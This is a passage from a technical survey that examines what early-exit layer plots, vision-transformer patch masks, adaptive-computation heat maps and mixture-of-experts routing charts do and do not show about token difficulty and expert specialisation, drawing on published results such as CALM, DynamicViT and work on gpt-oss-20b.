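2. Compute $p = e^{-2n(\max(0,\,\delta - \hat{E}))^2}$. This limits how likely such a low average would be if the true average were above the tolerance.
3. If $p \leq \epsilon$, accept the threshold and try the next lower one. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

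Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the tolerance is 0.1. If a threshold of 0.90 gives an average distance of 0.05, $p$ is about 0.007 and the threshold passes. If 0.85 gives 0.08, $p$ is about 0.45 and the search ends, so the system uses 0.90. The formula used in practice is somewhat tighter. A second version of the procedure compares both texts with a human-written reference and limits how much worse the early-exit text may be.

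This procedure does not measure how hard any token is. The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token at a tolerance of 0.1.

| Confidence test | News summaries | English to French | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| State saturation | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

With state saturation, almost every summary token used all eight layers, so a coloured summary would be solid red. For question answering, the same test gives exactly 2.00 layers because it compares each layer with the previous one, so it can't stop a token before layer 2. A histogram of those exits would have one bar, and the definition of the test would determine its position.

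Schuster and colleagues also measured how early the answer was available, using an oracle test that is given the final layer's top word and stops at the first layer with the same top word. On the summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 layers per token and the softmax test used 5.73 at the tolerance above, so the average token went through about four more layers after the full model's choice first ranked top. Some of those early matches may have been luck, since a word can rank top at one layer, drop, and return to the top later. Still, much of the depth in such a plot reflects how strict the exit test is.

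### What the threshold does to the ranking

A stricter threshold can change which of two tokens exits first, as well as making tokens exit later. Suppose a model has exits at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, and its confidence for two tokens at those exits is as follows.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Exit at 0.7 | Exit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 4 | 16 |
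| Token B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.7, token A looks easier than token B. At 0.9 the order reverses, although the model did the same arithmetic on each token as before and only the threshold changed. At 0.95 both tokens stop at layer 16 and look equally hard.

The reversal happens because the two confidence curves cross. If A's confidence had been higher than B's at every layer, no threshold could have made B exit before A. A reader can't tell from a single coloured text whether the curves cross, but could check with a plot of the whole curves or of exit layers at several thresholds.

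CALM's threshold can also change within one text. An early mistake can disturb more of the output than a late one, so Schuster and colleagues relax the test as the text gets longer:

$$\lambda'(t) = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Here $\lambda$ is the base threshold, $t$ the token's position, $N$ the maximum output length and $\tau$ the speed of the decline. With their setting for summaries under the softmax test, $\tau = 4$, a base threshold of 0.8 starts at 0.82 and ends near 0.72. Two tokens with the same confidence of 0.75 would then get different colours if one came at the start and the other at the end. A reader could easily conclude that summaries get easier as they go on.

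Kaplan shows how much the threshold matters when comparing kinds of text. He calibrated a separate threshold for each of seven sets of prompts, so that 90 percent of early answers would be acceptable to the full model. The results ranged from 0.30 for arithmetic word problems to 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. Two of the sets covered the same sixty topics, one in English and one in Chinese. With separate thresholds, 21.8% of the English tokens and 7.6% of the Chinese tokens exited early. With 0.98 for both, the figures were 9.1% and 7.6%. Most of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the thresholds. The higher Chinese threshold does reflect a real difference, since the early answers were less reliable in Chinese, but the topics were identical and so can't explain it. (No native speaker checked the translations.)

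How often tokens exit early depends on the text as well as the threshold. At the common threshold of 0.98, with the same model and exit, arithmetic tokens exited early more than five times as often as tokens of the English explanations. The difference doesn't necessarily reflect how hard the problem is to solve. Kaplan attributes it to the formulaic prose that surrounds the numbers.

### A poor reading looks like a hard token

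Every softmax-based exit needs a readout, which turns an intermediate state into word probabilities. Kaplan compared several readouts on the same states from layer 12 of a 24-layer model and counted how often the early answer was acceptable.

| Readout applied to the layer-12 state | Acceptable early answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own output matrix | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| The same, after a fitted rotation | 5% to 10% |
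| After a rotation and one overall rescaling | 35% to 47% |
| After an unrestricted fitted matrix | 61% to 78% |

The model did the same computation in every row, but a researcher using the first readout would conclude that almost no tokens were ready halfway through, while one using the last would conclude that most were.

The readout can also favour one kind of text. A matrix that Kaplan fitted on prose gave acceptable answers for 66.3% of prose tokens but only 16.5% of code tokens, while a matrix fitted on code reached 62.2% on code. An exit plot based on the prose matrix would make code look very hard, mainly because that matrix wasn't fitted to code. A single matrix fitted on prose, code and extracted facts did about as well on each as the matrix made for it, so this bias is fairly easy to remove.

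In CALM, Schuster and colleagues address this problem by training every decoder layer to predict the next word, with more weight on the later layers. An early exit in their model therefore shows what a layer can do when trained this way, which may differ from what the same layer would do in an ordinary language model.

### Do common words leave early?

Exit plots may also mostly sort words by frequency. In *FREE*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) applied early exit to an image-captioning model. They coloured words red if they exited at layers 1 to 12, green at 13 to 24 and black at 25 to 32, and labelled these groups easy, intermediate and hard. They report that common words mostly came from the early layers and rare words from the deeper ones, and conclude that the model treats frequent tokens as easy.

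The claim is plausible, because a model can guess "the" or "and" from grammar with little help from the image. But Bajpai and Hanawal base it on looking at outputs. They give no word counts and no correlation between frequency and exit layer, and one of their examples fits the claim badly. In a caption for a picture of a zebra, the initial layers produced "A zebra standing in a snowy field" and deeper ones produced "with a wall behind". "Zebra" and "snowy" are surely rarer in English than "with" and "a". Here, how obvious each thing is in the picture seems to explain the exit layer better than word frequency does.

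Comparing a word's exit layers across captions would help to separate the effect of the word's fixed properties from the effect of its context. If "with" exits at about the same layer in every caption, its frequency or some other fixed property would be enough to explain its colour. If its exit layer varies with the image and the preceding words, the plot also contains information about context.

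The colours also suggest more exit points than the network has. The captioning model has 32 layers, with exits at layers 3, 6, 9, 12, 24, 27 and 30. No token can stop between 12 and 24, so every green word stopped at exactly layer 24. A token that could have exited at layer 13 would get the same colour as one that needed all 24 layers. Bajpai and Hanawal had found that simple exits in the middle of such a model did worse than earlier ones, so they gave each exit its own transformer layer, trained to imitate the final layer's states. An "early" word has therefore passed through a layer that the original model doesn't contain.

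Their exit counts for question answering suggest that the coloured captions are selective. On three datasets, only 24% to 32% of exits came at layer 12 or before, and the largest shares came at layers 27 and 30. The fractions listed for each dataset total 74% to 81%, so the rest presumably ran through all the layers.

Bajpai and Hanawal also found that accuracy sometimes rose when they lowered the threshold, because the model had the right answer at an early layer but got it wrong at a later one. For such inputs, a late exit doesn't show that the extra layers were needed.

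### Skipped layers and the tokens that follow

A token that exits at layer 3 has no state at layer 4 for later tokens to use, so the system has to supply a substitute. A token's exit layer can therefore depend on where earlier tokens exited.

CALM copies the last available state to the layers above. To measure the effect of this copying, Schuster and colleagues used the oracle, which always picks the full model's top word, so copying was the only possible source of error. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Each layer converts a state into two vectors, a key and a value, before attention uses it. When they copied these vectors from the exit layer instead of the state, however, the score fell to 23.02.

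So copying did little harm to the quality of the text in this eight-layer model when each layer made its own conversion. This doesn't show whether copying changed the layer at which each token exited. Testing that would require running the same text once with all layers on and once with copying, then comparing each token's exit layer.

In Kaplan's results, wrong words are a larger problem than copied states. He made a 24-layer model exit at layer 12 for every token, and the text became incoherent after a median of about eight tokens. Each wrong word becomes part of the context for the next one, and the readout, which was fitted on the full model's own text, is least reliable once the text starts to differ from that. Confidence late in such a text therefore depends partly on errors caused by earlier exits.

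*ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) predicts the missing states instead of copying them. A small trained network estimates what the token's final state would have been, and the skipped layers compute their keys and values from this estimate. *ADEPT* also uses a different exit test, which adds up the token's states from all previous layers, each scaled to length 1, and stops the token when its current state points in nearly the same direction as the sum.

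Yoo and colleagues contrast this with two older systems. DeeBERT stops when the entropy of a layer's prediction is low enough, and PABEE stops when a set number of consecutive layers have made the same prediction. Suppose four layers in a row favour "bank", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36. PABEE would stop if the required number were four. DeeBERT would probably continue because the remaining probability is still spread widely across other words. ADEPT's decision would depend on directions that can't be worked out from these numbers. An exit at layer 10 therefore means "confident" in DeeBERT, "consistent" in PABEE and "moving in a steady direction" in ADEPT.

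In their main comparison, Yoo and colleagues report that ADEPT matched the original model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with 20% less computation. Other methods worsened perplexity by 225% and 216% for the same reduction in computation. The comparison doesn't show that ADEPT's exits are better at finding easy tokens, because ADEPT changes both the exit test and the repair of skipped states. Yoo and colleagues also report that DeeBERT and PABEE could make an exit decision only for the first generated token, so there is no token-by-token pattern to compare.

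### An illustrated distribution and a measured one

*TIDE* includes a diagram that fits the usual reading that easy tokens exit early. In a 32-layer model, "the" exits at layer 8, "cat" exits at layer 16, and "sat", which the paper describes as semantically loaded, uses all 32. The three tokens take 56 layer computations instead of 96, a saving of 42%.

The measured distribution is very different. Across 16 prompts containing 322 tokens, 16 tokens exited a 32-layer DeepSeek model at layer 11 and the other 306 exited at layer 31.

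Even the 16 exits at layer 11, 5% of the total, seem to conflict with the paper's calibration results. *TIDE* counted a token as converged when its state had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with its final state. All 339,853 calibration tokens converged at layer 31, which the paper calls the penultimate checkpoint, so it's odd that any token exits at layer 11.

The two results involve different thresholds. The 0.98 threshold only produces labels for training the exit routers. When the system runs, a token exits if a router's score is above a second threshold, which *TIDE* set at 0.85 and then at 0.50. The score predicts the label, and it can be high for a token that would fail the cosine test. The text also differed, since calibration used Wikipedia articles and the test used questions about reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. And "converged at layer 31" may mean only that every token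 had converged by then, some of them earlier, since according to the paper's limitations section "nearly all" tokens converge only at that checkpoint.

The number 16 is suspicious because there were also 16 prompts. In the second model, Qwen3 8B, the lower router threshold produced 11 exits at layer 11 and 5 at layer 23, again 16 in total. Both totals would make sense if one token per prompt, perhaps the first, exited early. *TIDE* doesn't list the tokens, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the early exits depend on a token's position in the prompt and have little to do with whether the word is easy.

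Layer 31 may be the last of the 32 layers, because the algorithm in *TIDE* appears to number them from zero. The calibration would then have compared each final state with itself, and every token would have passed. That would explain why all tokens also converged at layer 35 of the 36-layer Qwen3 and layer 11 of the 12-layer GPT-2. In any case, the system runs every layer and picks the exit afterwards, so no states are missing. *TIDE* attributes its 7.2% reduction in the time to process a prompt to a shorter final step and more efficient code. The paper reports that 98% to 99% of generated tokens exit early, but this does not show that those tokens needed less of the network.

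### When does the top word stop changing?

Settling depth removes the threshold. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applies the logit lens at every layer and defines the settling layer of token $t$ as

$$\ell_t^* = \min\{\ell : \hat{v}_t^{(\ell')} = \hat{v}_t^{(L-1)} \text{ for all } \ell' \geq \ell\},$$

where $\hat{v}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the top word at layer $\ell$ and $L-1$ is the last layer, counting from zero. If the top words at six successive layers are "a", "bank", "river", "bank", "bank", "bank", the token settles at the fourth of them, although "bank" first appeared at the second. An exit rule working at the second layer couldn't know that the answer was about to change. The settling layer is only known once the full model has run, so it can't save any computation, but it supports a firmer statement than an exit layer does: from this layer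 on, this readout gave the same top word.

Hu ran six open models on nine prompts, covering three topics at three levels of complexity. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20b, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers.

Late settling still doesn't imply a hard token. Hu used the logit lens without a fitted correction, which Kaplan's comparison of readouts shows can fail badly in a model's middle layers. A word may have been decided well before the logit lens could detect it. Early settling is ambiguous too. The Llama base model settled earliest, but in one run of 2,048 tokens it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens. The next word in a loop is very predictable, so some of the early settling could come from repetition.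 Hu always took the most probable word and used no chat formatting, both of which encourage such loops.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared intermediate layers with the final layer in eight models, using 100 prompts from each of four datasets. In almost all the models, the similarity between a given layer's states and the final states varied little from input to input. They conclude that the pattern is largely a property of the model. It also changes with training. Across Pythia's training checkpoints, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B became similar to its final output at a later layer than the base version did. A sentence can therefore shift to a later layer in a histogram without having become harder.

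Wei and colleagues also estimated the largest share of layers that early exit could skip. They based exits on how similar each layer's word scores were to the final ones, and searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than 5% in accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B could skip 2.13% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.04%. On a broad knowledge test, the figures were 4.69% and 0.18%. The last figure means skipping one layer for about every 17 tokens, so a histogram of exit layers would show almost every token at the final layer. The decline across generations isn't uniform, since Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen2 7B on their overall measure of suitability for early exit. Of the six models they tested in this way, gpt-oss-20b scored highest and could skip 4.48% of its layers on the mathematics problems and 7.26% on the knowledge test.

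gpt-oss-20b is therefore the model best suited to early exit in one study and the one that settles latest in the other. The studies used different prompts, but their different measures explain the disagreement fairly well. Wei and colleagues found that the model's word scores, taken together, resembled the final scores from early on, while small differences kept changing the order of the leading candidates. Hu looks only at the top-ranked word, so a near-tie that keeps flipping counts as unsettled. If a model has narrowed its choice to "big" and "large" by layer 6 but switches between them until layer 20, the plot could show either layer.

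Kaplan's exit rates varied enormously with the kind of text, but this need not conflict with the other study, because the two again measured different things. States can approach their final form at a similar rate on all texts even when the word probabilities become decisive at different rates. Kaplan found that the similarity of states at neighbouring layers was almost useless for predicting whether an early answer would be acceptable, with correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. If plots of state similarity and plots of word confidence carry such different information, a reader who wants to know about the input should prefer plots of word confidence.

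### Agreement with the full model

Researchers usually judge an early exit by whether the full model would have given the same answer. The strictest version requires the same top word, as in CALM's oracle. CALM's calibration compares whole texts instead, so "long and wonderful" can count as close to "wonderful and long". Kaplan uses a looser test for single tokens, accepting an early word if it belongs to the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of most probable words that together have 90 percent of the probability.

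The early-exit literature calls this kind of agreement fidelity, a term easily confused with the faithfulness of an explanation. High agreement shows that stopping early barely changed the output, but it doesn't show that the token stopped because it was easy.

A high acceptance rate may not even show that the output is still good. Suppose the full model's next token is a digit, and it assigns 7, 8, 9 and 5 probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The first three add up to only 0.75, so the nucleus includes all four, and an early exit that writes any of them passes, although at most one is correct. In Kaplan's arithmetic test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had an acceptance rate of 87.4% at a threshold of 0.7, the highest of his seven prompt sets, but solved only 12 of the 60 problems.

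Kaplan explains the gap by counting tokens. A typical response has about 200, of which perhaps five carry the answer. If all five were wrong and the rest matched, agreement would still be 97.5%. In one case the model had to divide 75 miles by 5 gallons. It began plausibly, describing the division of one quantity by another, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number not in the question. Raising the threshold to 0.85 helped the 7-billion-parameter model, which then solved 34 problems, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 10 to 11.

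The same thing could happen with a wrong date or name in ordinary prose, where there is no answer key to check against. Kaplan therefore recommends that every evaluation of early exit include at least one set of prompts with checkable answers and report the results on that set separately.

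## What do maps of kept image patches and counts of active experts show?

Vision transformers often work on a grid of 14 by 14 image patches. If the network drops some of them, researchers can show which ones it kept by greying out the rest. Even when this mask is accurate and leaves only a dog visible, the network may have used information from the greyed-out patches to recognise the dog. It usually drops a patch only after several layers have processed it, and by then attention may have copied the patch's content elsewhere.

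### How a network drops a patch

DynamicViT, a system that Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*, describe, adds small scoring modules to a transformer. In a 12-layer network they sit before layers 4, 7 and 10. Each module does the following:

1. It computes a short vector for each patch, and another that averages over all the patches still present.
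2. From these two vectors it computes the probability of keeping the patch.
3. The network keeps a fixed number of patches with the highest probabilities and discards the others for good.

With 196 patches and a keep rate of 70%, 137 patches remain after the first cut, 96 after the second and 67 after the third. These numbers are the same for a crowded street and an empty sky, so a reader can learn about the image only from the positions of the kept patches. The network also has a class token, an extra token that represents the whole image. The network never drops this token and uses it to make the final prediction.

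Other systems let the number of patches vary. *IA-RED²* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2021) gives each patch a score between 0 and 1 and drops it if the score is below 0.5. During training, the reward for a correct answer is $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is the share of patches kept, and a wrong answer receives a penalty. The reward is 0.75 for a correct answer from half the patches and 0.91 for one from 30% of them. The heat maps show the scores, with zeros for patches already dropped.

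The network in *AdaViT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) decides before every layer which patches, attention heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) and whole sublayers to skip. It can skip a patch in one layer and use it in the next, so a single mask has to show one layer or combine several. Training penalises the squared difference between the share of patches used and a target. With a target of 70%, the penalty is the same for using 50% as for using 90%, so how much of the image a mask shows partly reflects the target that the engineers chose.

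### Pictures and accuracy figures

Rao and colleagues suggest that DynamicViT is more interpretable because it locates the parts of an image that contribute most to the classification. They base this on example images in which the kept patches narrow to the object over the three rounds of pruning. Their measurements concern accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and all the pruned networks in the table use the same amount of computation.

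| How the network chooses patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | 79.8% |
| Learned scores | 79.3% |
| Attention from the class token | 78.1% |
| At random | 77.5% |
| By a rule that ignores the image | 73.4% |

Choosing patches by learned scores gives accuracy 1.8 points higher than choosing them at random, which is fair evidence that the scores carry information about which patches are useful. But random choice lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points. A network with an arbitrary mask would still classify most images correctly, so a correct answer gives little support to the particular mask used.

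Pan and colleagues say they chose the images for their heat-map comparison at random, which makes those images better evidence than hand-picked ones. On ImageNet, their network, which learns which patches to drop, reached 79.1% accuracy, against 78.4% when patches were dropped at random. On video clips of human actions, the learned choice did worse, with an error rate of 35.3% against 34.3% for random dropping. They maintain that the system still learned to identify informative patches, and refer to further illustrations. They guess that video is so repetitive that dropping patches at random does little harm. That could explain why random dropping did well, but not why the learned choice did worse.

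Meng and colleagues report that AdaViT more than doubles efficiency for a 0.8% drop in accuracy. This result combines the effects of skipping patches, heads and sublayers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping patches. They use visualisations to support the claim that complex scenes receive more computation than simple pictures of one object. In *A-ViT*, Yin, Vahdat and colleagues (2021) let each patch stop at its own layer. They also point to example images when they say the result aligns "surprisingly well with image semantics".

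### What a dropped patch leaves behind

Suppose patch A has the value 10 and patch B has the value 2. In the first layer, attention adds 30% of A's value to B, which raises B to 5. The network then drops A and classifies the image from B. The mask shows A in grey, although more than half of B's value came from A.

In DynamicViT, all the patches pass through three full layers before any are removed, and the class token can read from every one of them. Pan and colleagues observe that their network keeps almost all patches through its first four layers and removes the background afterwards. They explain that the later heat maps pick out parts of objects because each token's information has by then gone through "global interaction and fusion". This also means that the greyed-out background could influence the remaining patches during the first four layers.

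The timing also affects the comparison with random dropping. The random baseline removed 30% of the patches before the first layer, while the learned system let nearly all of them mix first. Some of the learned system's 0.7-point advantage on ImageNet may therefore come from dropping patches later rather than choosing them better. The video experiment is a cleaner comparison because both systems dropped patches before the first layer, and random dropping did better there.

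An experiment with much heavier pruning also suggests leakage. *Which Tokens to Use?* (Haurum et al., 2023) compared ten ways of dropping or merging patches. One, Top-K, keeps the patches that receive the most attention from the class token. When it kept 25% of the patches at each of three cuts, leaving 49, then 12, then 3, the network still classified 72.9% of ImageNet images correctly, choosing among 1,000 categories. Three patches, about 1.5% of the image, are unlikely to hold enough information for that by themselves. More likely, the class token and the surviving patches had collected much of what they needed earlier in the network.

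A variant called EViT averages the discarded patches into one extra token instead of deleting them. This raised accuracy to 74.2% at the same keep rate, so the discarded patches apparently contained useful information. A mask for EViT would show these patches in grey even though their average remains in the network.

An experimenter could test for leakage directly by reusing part of DynamicViT's training method. During training, Rao and colleagues leave the dropped patches in place but, from the cut onwards, set to zero the attention that all other tokens pay to them. The experimenter could take the finished mask, block the same patches from the first layer onwards, and run the image again. If the answer stays the same, the visible patches were sufficient. A changed answer could mean that the prediction depended on the greyed-out patches, but a network trained on complete early layers may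 also fail because the input has become unfamiliar. The experimenter should therefore block an equal number of random patches for comparison.

### Circles and simple rules

Haurum and colleagues also tried masks that don't depend on the image, keeping only the patches nearest the centre. They trained all the methods in one codebase and tested them on several datasets, including ImageNet and NABirds, which has 555 classes of bird. Without dropping any patches, the network scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 80.6% on NABirds.

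| Share kept at each cut | ImageNet, central circle | ImageNet, Top-K | Birds, central circle | Birds, Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| 70% | 77.4% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 70.5% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 76.3% |

At a keep rate of 90%, a circle does almost as well as a mask fitted to the image, so high accuracy after light pruning is not evidence that a mask has found the important parts. The bird results at a 50% keep rate are better evidence for image-specific masks, because Top-K loses almost no accuracy there and the circle loses more than 8 points. Telling similar birds apart presumably depends on small details that can be anywhere in the frame.

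DynamicViT's trained scoring module had no clear advantage over the simple attention rule. Both reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet at a keep rate of 70%, although Rao and colleagues had found a 1.2-point gap between them. When the keep rate was 25%, DynamicViT's accuracy fell to 60.3%, well below that of the circle.

Haurum and colleagues compare masks directly using intersection over union, also called Jaccard overlap. Two random masks that each keep 98 of 196 patches share about 49 patches, which gives a score of about 0.33.

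When only the keep rate changed, the masks of Top-K, EViT and DynamicViT stayed consistent, and the smaller mask was mostly contained in the larger one. When the size of the network changed, the masks had very low similarity at every keep rate, so a small and a large network pruned by the same method keep rather different parts of the same photograph. Each mask could still be faithful to its own network, but neither can be read as a map of where the evidence in the photograph lies.

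Haurum and colleagues compared other methods with Top-K and found that the similarity between a method's masks and Top-K's was a moderate predictor of the difference in accuracy. They infer that pruned networks are not very sensitive to which patches they keep. If so, several different masks can support about the same performance, and there is no special reason to treat the one in the picture as the explanation.

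Averages over many images can also mislead, because an average mask reflects how people compose photographs at least as much as how the network treats any one image. The averaged masks correlated moderately to strongly across collections, and earlier work had found that such averages favour the centre. Haurum and colleagues suggest that photographers' habits are responsible, since the sky is usually at the top and the subject near the middle. Yet the masks for individual images overlapped very little with the central circles.

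### Counting active sub-networks

Scardapane and colleagues also recommend plotting the number of experts that ran for each token. This plot would be useless for most of the expert layers described earlier, because the router always selects the same number of experts (two per token in Mixtral).

Wójcik, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Computation Modules*, make the number vary. They replace parts of each layer with four small sub-networks, called learners, which have a fixed order. A gate chooses a number $k$ for each token, and the output is the sum of the first $k$ learners:

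$$h(z,k) = \sum_{n=1}^{k} s_n(z),$$

where $z$ is the token's state and $s_n$ is the $n$th learner. Each learner corrects the combined output of those before it, so a higher $k$ means a closer approximation to the original part. In some places $k$ can be zero. The heat maps colour each patch by how many learners it used, and the brightest patches tend to lie on the main object.

In the gate's first training phase, Wójcik and colleagues label each token by how hard it is to imitate one part of the network on that token. They measure how far the output of one, two, three and four learners is from the output of the part the learners replace. If the errors are 1.00, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.35, the third learner reduces the error by only 10%, so with a suitable threshold the token gets the label 3. This label needn't be related to how much the patch matters for the classification, so a bright patch in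 the map may not be a difficult or important part of the image. Later training of the whole network can also change the gate's choices.

That later training includes a budget term, which penalises any difference between the average share of learners used and a target. With a target of 0.6, patches use about 2.4 of the four learners on average. Wójcik and colleagues found that with this term alone, the gates settled on the same number of learners for every token, which made the heat map uniform. They therefore added one term that rewards varied choices within an image and another that rewards differences in total computation between images. With only the first added, the maps showed contrast, but every image used about the same amount of computation. Adding only the second made computation vary between images but left the individual maps uniform.

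The contrast in the published maps comes from the training objective, which would also push a photograph of plain sky towards having bright and dark patches. The positions of the bright patches are learned and may well be informative, but their brightness can't be used to measure how much the computation needed varies across the image. Wójcik and colleagues support the claim that the bright regions are meaningful with examples from images and speech. Their measurements on 5,000 images instead show that two or three learners could reproduce the original part's output for most tokens.

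### Comparison with human eyes

Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, made an early attempt to check a computation map against outside data. Their network is an older, convolutional type that passes an image through blocks of successive units. At each position, every unit produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and computation there stops when the scores add up to 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it stops after the fourth unit. The map plots ponder cost, which is the number of units used plus the amount by which the scores fell short of 1 before the last unit, here 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. Training penalises the average ponder cost, with a strength that the researchers set.

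Figurnov and colleagues compared their maps with the eye movements of 24 people looking at 4,000 images. People's gaze in this dataset strongly favours the centre, even when nothing of interest is there. The researchers therefore blurred the maps and added a fixed central blob, tuning the blur and the blob's weight on part of the data. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the blob alone scored 83.4, and the maps of two networks, each combined with the blob, scored 84.6 and 84.7. The improvement is real but small, and most of the score can be achieved with a blob that is the same for every image. The abstract nonetheless describes the maps as correlating "surprisingly well" with eye fixations.

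Dark regions in these maps still contribute to the prediction. When computation stops at a position, the network copies the position's last value forward, where neighbouring positions can still use it, and the final prediction averages over all positions.

Pan and colleagues used another human standard, outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. Their heat maps scored 49.4 for overlap with the outlines, while the network's raw attention in one early layer scored 46.4. Their maps scored 70.4 for the share of pixels classified correctly, but raw attention from the next layer scored 71.9. Whether their maps outscore raw attention therefore depends on the layer and the measure.

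Either test could give a higher score to the wrong map. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them, and one map highlights the boat while another highlights the water. People look at the boat and outline it, so the boat map scores higher. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the boat map is more plausible, but the water map is more faithful.

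## Do experts specialise in the topics that routing plots suggest?

Suppose a routing plot shows that one expert processed an unusually large share of the tokens in court judgments. Researchers have proposed at least five accounts of experts that would fit such a plot:

- The expert handles a broad domain, here law.
- It handles particular tokens, such as "v." or "plaintiff", that happen to be common in judgments.
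- It performs one narrow task, such as completing citations.
- It handles a bundle of unrelated things, perhaps legal citations and cooking recipes, and the plotted corpus contained no recipes.
- It belongs to a core of experts that the layer uses for almost everything, and the plot included too little other text to show this.

### Similar states lead to similar experts

Wang and colleagues explain routing without assuming that experts have specialities at all. The router's scores for a token with state $h$ can be written together as $Ph$, where $P$ is a matrix with one row per expert. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the difference between their scores is

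$$Ph_i - Ph_j = P(h_i - h_j).$$

If the two states are nearly the same, $h_i - h_j$ is small, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives another small difference. The simplest bound is $\|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$, where $\|P\|$ is the most that $P$ can stretch any vector. This bound is loose, because $P$ may stretch most strongly in a direction along which the states of real text hardly differ. Wang and colleagues therefore take the $r$ directions along which real states vary most and write $\Pi_r$ for the projection onto them:

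$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The last term covers everything the projection leaves out, and it is small if those $r$ directions capture most of the variation.

The converse fails because the router discards most of the state. In gpt-oss-20b, it reduces the state, a long list of numbers, to 32 scores. Suppose expert A has the vector (1, 0, 0) and expert B has (0, 1, 0). The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) are far apart, but both give A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the third number distinguishes legal from medical text, this router sends both kinds of text to A.

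Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts, in the middle layer of each of five models. Tokens with similar states had similar scores, but tokens with different states sometimes had similar scores too. In their abstract, they call similarity of states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage, but the measurements support only "sufficient". Even that needs a qualification, because the bound applies to the scores and not to the selection of experts. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny change in the state can change which one is selected.

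This account explains the domain charts fairly well. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that pairs from different collections had less similar states than pairs from the same collection. Since more similar texts also used more similar experts, a chart by domain will show a difference. But the states already differed before they reached the router, and language, formatting, writing style and anything else that makes states similar will have the same effect. The token account and the domain account can both be partly right, at different depths. A state in an early layer depends mostly on the token itself, and attention mixes in more of the context later, which is why "apple" used much the same experts in both contexts only in the first layers.

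Load balancing changes which similarities between tokens affect the choice of expert. Wang and colleagues model each state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is shared by all the tokens and $\xi_i$ differs between them. Suppose $\mu$ adds (3, 0, 0) to the scores of three experts. Nearly every token then goes to the first expert, and the balancing penalty is large. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the router until $\mu$ adds about the same amount to every score, say (1, 1, 1), which does not affect the choice. In a small batch of legal texts, $\mu$ could include whatever marks a text as legal. In the next batch $\mu$ would be different, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this constant change keeps the router from finding informative directions. That might explain why balancing over small batches left one model with the same expert usage for every topic.

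The proof assumes small scores and a simplified penalty. As evidence, Wang and colleagues show that the router of gpt-oss-20b suppresses the shared direction in deeper layers, but the router of Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without a balancing penalty, does not. However, the two models were also trained with different optimisers, and Trinity's states didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

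### One problem, sixty writers

If experts specialised in subject matter, two solutions to the same mathematics problem should use much the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested this on solutions to 30 competition questions written by 60 language models. They measured routing in three mixture-of-experts models, using the Jaccard overlap between the sets of experts that cover 80% of each text's routing. The overlap was about 60% both for different writers' solutions to the same question and for one writer's solutions to different questions. It was much higher for one writer's repeated solutions to the same question.

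The 60% means little by itself, because this measure stays high for almost any two texts when a layer uses its experts evenly. But changing the writer altered the routing as much as changing the question did, so a plot that compares two subjects using texts from two different sources could be showing a difference between the sources rather than the subjects.

The result counts against the narrower claim that particular problems, or the ideas needed to solve them, have their own experts. It doesn't rule out experts for broad domains, because every text in the test was a solution to a competition problem in mathematics, and an expert specialised in mathematics would have been active in all of them.

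### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Domain charts usually record routing while a model reads existing text. Wang and colleagues found that this can be a poor guide to routing while the model generates text. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of prompts that matched in one respect and differed in another. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, another for the same concept in plain or in mathematical language, and a third for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, the model used nearly identical experts while it read the prompts. During generation, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which.

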